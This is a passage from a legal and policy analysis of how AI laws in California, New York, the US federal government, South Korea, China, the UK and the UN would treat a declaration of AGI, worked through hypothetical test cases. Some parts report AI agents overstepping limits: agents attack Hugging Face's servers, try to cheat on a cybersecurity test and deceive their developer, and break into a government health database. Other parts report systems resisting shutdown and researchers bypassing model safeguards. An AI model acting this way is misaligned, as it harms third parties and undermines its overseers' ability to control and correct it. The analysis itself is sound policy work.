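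The first three require actual harm, which became a problem after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Other readings besides Snow's are possible. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether any of the three laws required a report of the breach. The breach most plausibly fits the fourth kind of incident. The exception for tests designed to make the agents deceive their developer may not apply, because the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Somebody would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

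Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after the attack Wiener said choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August the company was asking the state to strengthen it. The attack may not have triggered a report, even though an attack on another company's servers is much better evidence of danger than an executive's opinion that a model is AGI.

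### Could the states change their definitions?

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature.

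A widely accepted claim of AGI for a small model would be relevant to this review, because it would suggest that the compute threshold was missing something important. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after the law passed that more efficient methods could produce riskier models with less than 10^26 operations. It gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models fell below the threshold even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The legislature also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

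AGI would be a poor replacement for the compute threshold under the criteria the department must consider: whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on the first two criteria and less well on the third, while AGI does badly on all three. A threshold based on specific dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend, although a developer still couldn't be certain before training whether a model would meet it.

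New York's regulator has more freedom. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Without a new law, it could probably require large frontier developers to notify it when they conclude that a model is AGI, but it could not extend that requirement to smaller companies because the statute sets the thresholds.

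### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that overrides the three state acts, so they remained in place.

The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI since December 2025, when the president signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can use an executive order to have the Justice Department sue a state, but not to repeal the state's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move to pre-empt state AI laws since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an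 agency has the power to do so. The group is right about a president acting alone, but its claim about agencies is less certain, because a regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the authority to make it.

Congress could override these state laws, and some members have tried. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the bill covered laws on AI development, which would almost certainly include these three. In exchange, leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports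 that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. That standard could replace some state duties without overriding state law. California and New York can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state rule. Illinois can accept federal compliance more broadly, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

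### Cases A, B and C under the state laws

The developer in Cases A and B is above both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer whether or not it declares AGI. In California and New York, it became a frontier developer when it started training the model. In both cases it is required to produce the same kinds of documents: a framework, a transparency report, incident reports and summaries of internal use. The declaration in Case A adds a duty only if the company's framework attaches one to it. The declaration could also be used as evidence if the company had played down the model's risks.

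Case C, the small model that outside testers also accept as AGI, escapes all three laws. Its training took 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is under a twentieth of the threshold. Counting generously would not close the gap. In the EU, the computing used to write synthetic training data could have pushed this model over the line. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, and even if a court counted it, a model with 10^12 active parameters would have had to write

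(10^26 − 4.5 × 10^24) ÷ (2 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^13 tokens

to make up the difference. That is 48 trillion tokens, more than three times as much text as the Case C model learned from.

If the developer in Case C earned $10 billion a year, it would still not be a frontier developer unless it had trained a larger model. Even OpenAI could release the Case C model without a transparency report, because the model is not a frontier model and the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents apply only to those. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 are an exception, because they cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. They would protect an OpenAI employee who warned the attorney general about such a risk from a small AGI, but an employee of the small developer in Case C would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

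## What could the US federal government do?

One federal statute mentions AGI, unlike the EU AI Act and the three state laws. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI but puts no duties on companies. The federal measures that did affect companies in 2026 came from the president and the Commerce Department, and none required anyone to decide whether a model was AGI.

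### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Section 1535, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-in-command of each armed service has a seat. It must meet at least once every three months.

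The committee's main job is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how commanders could override such a system. The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires on 31 December 2027.

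Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" in this section but did not define AGI, as the national security law site Lawfare also points out. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, an article on the proposal, used IBM's description of AGI as matching or exceeding people at "any task". The missing definition does little harm here because a committee can plan for AGI without deciding whether any particular system qualifies.

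An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), did define AGI, as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes this a loose standard, since a system might qualify before it had matched humans at any task. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", with the same leaders, reporting date and expiry date. Section 1535 covers advanced AI more broadly and has more on risk and human control, while the bill had more on how to pay for AGI, including loans and purchase commitments. Neither version would have imposed duties on companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which a congressman offered to the next defence bill in June 2026, would define AGI by comparison with human experts.

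The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the committee's existence or any of its work. The committee may have met privately, because the law requires publication only of the final report.

### Early government access to new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models, which works as follows:

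1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

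The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

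Officials finished the scheme in early August and discussed it with the leading AI companies at the White House, but did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the discussions, cited in The Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). By their account, the scheme covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities but exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This exemption is odd on security grounds, because a developer can shut off access to a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one that people have already downloaded.

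Ramkumar's sources also warned that developers and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered as something the public didn't know. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise. Officials would keep the tests secret but publish a rough screen based on computing or capability, so that developers could at least tell whether to expect a review.

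A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory for anyone who wants to sell to the government. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal purchasing rules can impose the mandate that the June order disclaims. The Pentagon committee's policy could have the same effect if the department refused to buy AGI-like systems that had not passed certain tests.

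### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used a much older power. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence for something, covering its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including some of Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's statement in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

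The concern was hacking. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Bypassing them would let a user find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with the models.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Its letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to them on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found no clear public explanation of why officials changed their minds.

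Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several weak points:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.
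- Users reached the models over the internet and never received a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power already.
- The military intelligence rules concern particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

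Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, which is very little time for a court to decide a new question of law, and their withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide. Unless a court rejects Commerce's reasoning, the department could use it again.

### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were under restriction. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the list of participants. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Axios reported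 on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because they have most of its features, though no single step creates a licensing system. OpenAI showed officials its model and delayed the launch until they were satisfied, and it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased them. The think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the result "de facto involuntary licensing" in June.

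Other critics doubt that safety was the main motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing, and suggests that officials were punishing the company for trying to limit military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress is more cautious about the motive and accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review.

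A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' model releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, two people familiar with the matter described officials dictating which organisations got early access, which OpenAI and Anthropic had previously decided themselves.

The text of the June order supports the denial better than its critics acknowledge. The Center for American Progress calls the letter to Anthropic "a stark contradiction" of section 3(c), but that section covers only the voluntary scheme, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export controls without contradicting the order. This also means that section 3(c) gives a developer very little protection.

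No published legal order required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Ramkumar's sources also thought that Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit their models, which would be strange under a true licensing system. But executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this scheme differs little from a licence in practice. They are worse off in one respect, because a licensing law would normally give them published criteria and a way to appeal.

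### The White House Accord

The administration asked for broader commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

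Deadlines for the accord were set on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Nobody could take a company to court simply for missing these dates, because the accord "does not create legally binding rules" (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A promise made under it could still become enforceable in other ways. If a company copied its commitment to hire an auditor into its published safety framework, California could penalise it for breaking the commitment. If it told customers that an auditor had checked its models when none had, a consumer regulator could investigate. The government could also write the same commitment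 into its contracts.

The signatories' audits could begin about a year before the first audits under Illinois law, but a one-page pact has little room for audit rules as detailed as those in Illinois.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description fits better, since the accord refers to possible future "laws or regulations". The commitments apply to a company because it signed, and declaring AGI would not add to them.

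### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and forbids it to acknowledge the old terms "in any applicable setting". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) groups the order, in its headline, with the president's renaming of a gulf and a lake.

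AI companies and researchers usually use superintelligence to mean something well beyond AGI. Guy Zidkia, a technology executive quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), defines it as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The order uses the term much more broadly. According to *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), the order defines Super Intelligence by referring to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers many systems that make predictions or recommendations, so an agency might now have to use the term Super Intelligence for a program that sorts its mail.

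In wording alone, this is the closest any country has come to officially recognising a very advanced AI, but it does not change any company's duties. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name*, an analysis for privacy professionals, that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now, though the new vocabulary creates work for people who must keep policies and contracts consistent. A president can choose what agencies call a technology in their letters, but only Congress can change a term in a statute.

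Trump has asked Congress to define Super Intelligence in law. His order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose the legislation. The proposal would change nothing unless Congress passed it, and its effect would then depend on the definition. If Congress kept the old meaning under the new name, the legal status of the systems it covers would not change. A narrower definition could accidentally take some systems out of laws that now cover all AI.

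Agencies have no deadline for switching to the new term and don't have to change documents they have already issued. Giella found in early December that some still used "AI". Trump said on 4 December that the new term was "much more accurate", but that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Cases A, B and C under federal powers

The table shows how the federal measures would apply to the large model in Cases A and B and the small one in Case C.

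| Measure | Cases A and B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | No duty | No duty |
| June order and voluntary scheme | Covered if the model is closed and reaches the NSA's threshold for hacking ability | Same test, with no minimum size in the order |
| Export-control letter | Possible if Commerce sees a national security risk | Possible on the same grounds |
| White House Accord | Applies only if the developer signed | Applies only if the developer signed |
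| Naming order | No duty | No duty |

The written rules treat Cases A and B the same, but officials might not. The letter to Anthropic apparently followed a warning from another company, so what officials hear about a model can matter as much as what it can do. A formal declaration of AGI would attract attention, and Commerce could cite it as evidence that foreign intelligence services would want the model. The developer in Case B might avoid that attention by saying less about an identical model. The developer in Case A could not predict the government's response, because no rule would tie it to the word AGI.

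Officials have a lot of room for this kind of judgement. The NSA's tests are classified, Commerce can write to one company and not its rivals, and neither has to publish its reasons. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly treats one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and refuses the other party's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the scheme is unpublished. Courts can strike down an order that goes beyond the law, but probably not before it has delayed a launch.

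Case C is more exposed to federal action than to the state laws, because neither the June order nor the export-control powers depend on training compute or revenue. The model might fall outside the voluntary scheme, since an AGI need not be especially good at hacking, but its developer would find it hard to tell without seeing the rules. A letter from Commerce like the one Anthropic received could have serious effects. A company that earned all its revenue from one model and had to withdraw it for 18 days would lose about 5% of a year's sales (18 ÷ 365), even if every customer came back.

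## What would follow in other countries and at the United Nations?

A declaration of AGI would have little direct legal effect outside the EU and the US either. South Korea ties its safety duties for advanced models to training compute. China regulates AI services offered to the public, whatever their size, and the United Kingdom relies mainly on voluntary testing. At the United Nations, a group of experts proposed a convention on AGI in 2025, but governments have not negotiated one.

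### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the law covers only three categories of AI: "high-impact", "high-performance" and generative. None of these categories depends on whether a system is AGI.

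A high-performance system is one whose training took at least 10^26 operations in total, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The American state laws use practically the same threshold. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the South Korean figure as 10^26 operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

Under Article 32 of the Act, the operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Jie reports that officials called these duties a world first, although the EU and California already had similar rules in force.

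High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in particular areas. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, gives recruitment and loan screening as examples. An operator needs a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, and records of the safety measures taken. It must also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The Stimson Center notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case its operator has both sets of duties.

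The large model is 4.8 times over the Korean threshold, so its developer would have the same safety duties with a formal declaration of AGI (Case A) or without one (Case B). In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the threshold, though the government expected some to soon.

Case C, the small model that outside testers accept as AGI, reaches only 4.5% of the training-compute threshold. It is slightly unclear whether the ministry could include it anyway. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an analysis of the draft rules, describes a test that covers systems above 10^26 operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". But Article 32 refers to systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by decree, so a developer could argue that the ministry has no power to designate a smaller one. If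 a bank used the Case C model to decide who gets a loan, the high-impact duties would apply regardless of the model's size.

The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which the developer in Cases A and B earns in less than 25 minutes. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### China

China has no single AI law. The main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that it could influence what many people think or do. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover most chatbots open to the public.

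Under a 2024 technical document on the assessment, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that threatens the political system. It then tests the model on a sample of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also tests whether the model refuses the questions it should and answers ordinary ones.

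In practice, a provider needs to complete this process before it opens a service to the public. That makes the Chinese system closer to prior approval than anything in EU or US law. But the assessment is mostly about content, so a model could pass it easily and still be very good at hacking. By the end of March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services, most of which nobody would call AGI.

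The Interim Measures don't apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that built AGI and kept it for its own engineers would therefore have no duty to register it under these rules, although other laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply.

Chinese officials use the term AGI as a goal for industry. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is a much lower standard. If a future Chinese law attached duties to the phrase without defining it, developers would first have to find out which meaning applied.

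### The United Kingdom

In July 2024 the British government promised to seek appropriate legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and no frontier AI law appears to be in force now. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models under agreements with their developers, but it has no statutory power to demand access.

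Declaring AGI would not change a British developer's duties under general laws on data protection, consumer rights and product safety.

| Rule | Cases A and B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: high-performance AI | Covered | Below the threshold |
| South Korea: high-impact AI | Depends on how customers use the model | Same |
| South Korea: transparency for generative AI | Covered if offered in Korea | Same |
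| China: assessment and registration | Required for a public service that could influence opinion | Same |
| United Kingdom | No special duty for frontier models | Same |

### The UN panel on AGI

The most direct proposal for international rules on AGI came from a panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a group of people who used to preside over the assembly. Jerome Glenn, who runs a research network called the Millennium Project, chaired it, and its members included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In its report of May 2025, the panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

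- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warning
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether the UN should have an agency for AGI.

The former presidents have influence but no formal power, so member states did not have to respond. None of the four measures appears to have been adopted.

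The UN did create two new bodies for AI, but both came from a broader agreement on digital technology that member states reached in 2024. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. The UN introduced the panel's preliminary report shortly before the dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

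The scientific panel performs part of the proposed observatory's role by giving governments a shared account of the evidence, but it can't certify a model or order a company to do anything.

### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the background, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

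France, which chaired the session, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The council is responsible for maintaining international peace and security, so if it decided that a particular AI system threatened peace, it could in principle impose binding measures on states without first calling the system AGI.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman asked for common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting incidents and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. He added that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

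Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models and check one another's compliance. These proposals are easier to put into practice than a convention on AGI because governments could agree on how to test whether a model helps with weapons without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

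The session was a briefing, where the council hears from speakers, so it created no new obligations for the companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the council that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told another UN meeting that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

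### What the G20 agreed to

Three weeks before the Security Council session, the American government persuaded the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, to support a set of principles on new technology. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the members agreed unanimously on 2 September to the non-binding principles, which call on them to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

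The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) ask governments to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also ask governments to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. They don't mention AI by name or advise against new regulators.

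A government could defend a law on AGI under these principles, because a system able to do most kinds of mental work doesn't belong to any one sector. The regulators for medicines, banks and aircraft would each see only part of what it did. The government would have to show a gap in existing law, which is a reasonable requirement. Opponents could use the principles more effectively against a law that duplicated regulators' existing powers.

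China and several European countries signed up too, but both China and the EU already have AI-specific rules, so their support gives little indication of what they will do next. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) notes that members still disagree a great deal about oversight and safety.

### Trump's objection and the talks with China

President Trump repeated the American position on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but his exact words are uncertain. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report, has "globalist" instead of "robust".

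Opposing robust regulation would rule out strict laws at home, while opposing globalist regulation would rule out only international control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also treats Trump's words as being about global rules, which fits better with the domestic audits that the administration had negotiated with AI companies. Either version makes a treaty with a strong international regulator very unlikely while Trump is president.

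Trump has been more willing to make arrangements directly with China. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such channels could stop problems from escalating.

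The American and Chinese governments use different names for their talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one announcing an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. Since Trump applies the term to all AI, the two sides probably mean the same thing. But the same mismatch could cause a serious dispute in a treaty about systems beyond human ability.

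Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a channel for the US and China to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. As of 17 November, though, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again two days later in Shenzhen, where Xi urged cooperation between the two countries on AI safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

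### What a treaty triggered by AGI would need

Countries would first have to agree on a definition. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study based on the views of 55 experts and public figures, defines AGI as general-purpose AI that can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously" to solve new and complex problems at least as well as people. The definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't require a system to edit its own code. A country might avoid a treaty that used the Millennium Project's definition by arguing that its best model couldn't edit its own code, even if the model could do almost any office job.

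Someone would then have to decide whether a system met the definition. Microsoft and OpenAI struggled to design a panel that both companies would trust, and rival governments would probably find it harder. Each government would want a say in any decision about its own laboratories, but giving each one a veto would make the decision worthless.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. General intelligence has no equivalent measurement. Inspectors would have to run long tests on a secret model, and the results could be out of date within weeks if the developer trained the model further or gave it better tools. Audits might therefore have to be continuous, and the Millennium Project's study raises the question of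 how that would work.

The treaty would also need a way to respond to breaches. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, as permanent members, could each veto a resolution against themselves. The treaty could instead allow its members to act without the council, but they would risk a serious conflict if they got the facts wrong.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the most detailed drafts, avoids having to define AGI by limiting compute. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would also have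 to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

The chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running perfectly would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

to reach the cap, which is about two years. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it would take longer. A secret group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be a slow way to break the agreement.

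This draft would prohibit the training runs in all three test cases. Cases A and B are 480 times over the cap. Case C, which falls below the compute thresholds in Europe, Korea and the American states, is 4.5 times over it. But the cap would also rule out many models that nobody considers AGI, including some that companies trained several years ago.

The main technical objection is that inspectors can't track improvements in training methods the way they can count chips. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could produce something like the Case C model within the cap after about 16 months. Scher and colleagues anticipate this, and their agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They accept that new methods could still make the agreement less effective. A ban on research is much harder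 to police than a limit on chips, because a small team can test an idea with little equipment. It would also restrict ordinary scientific work.

Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they offer their proposal as a direction for further research and policy. The channel between Washington and Beijing is far more modest, but for it to work, the two governments will at least have to agree on what counts as an incident serious enough to report.

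## Could a company become liable for saying it has built AGI?

A company that says it has built AGI takes on some legal risk, mainly under US rules against misleading customers and investors, and the risk grows considerably when the company is selling shares. The claim could also serve as evidence of negligence if the system later caused harm, but it would make very little difference under rules that impose liability without fault. No court appears to have ruled on whether a claim of AGI was misleading. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", Siegler saw no downside for OpenAI in using the term.

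### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. To win a case, it has to show that:

- a company said something, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead customers
- those customers were acting reasonably
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company also needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it, so an unsupported claim can break the law even if it turns out to be true.

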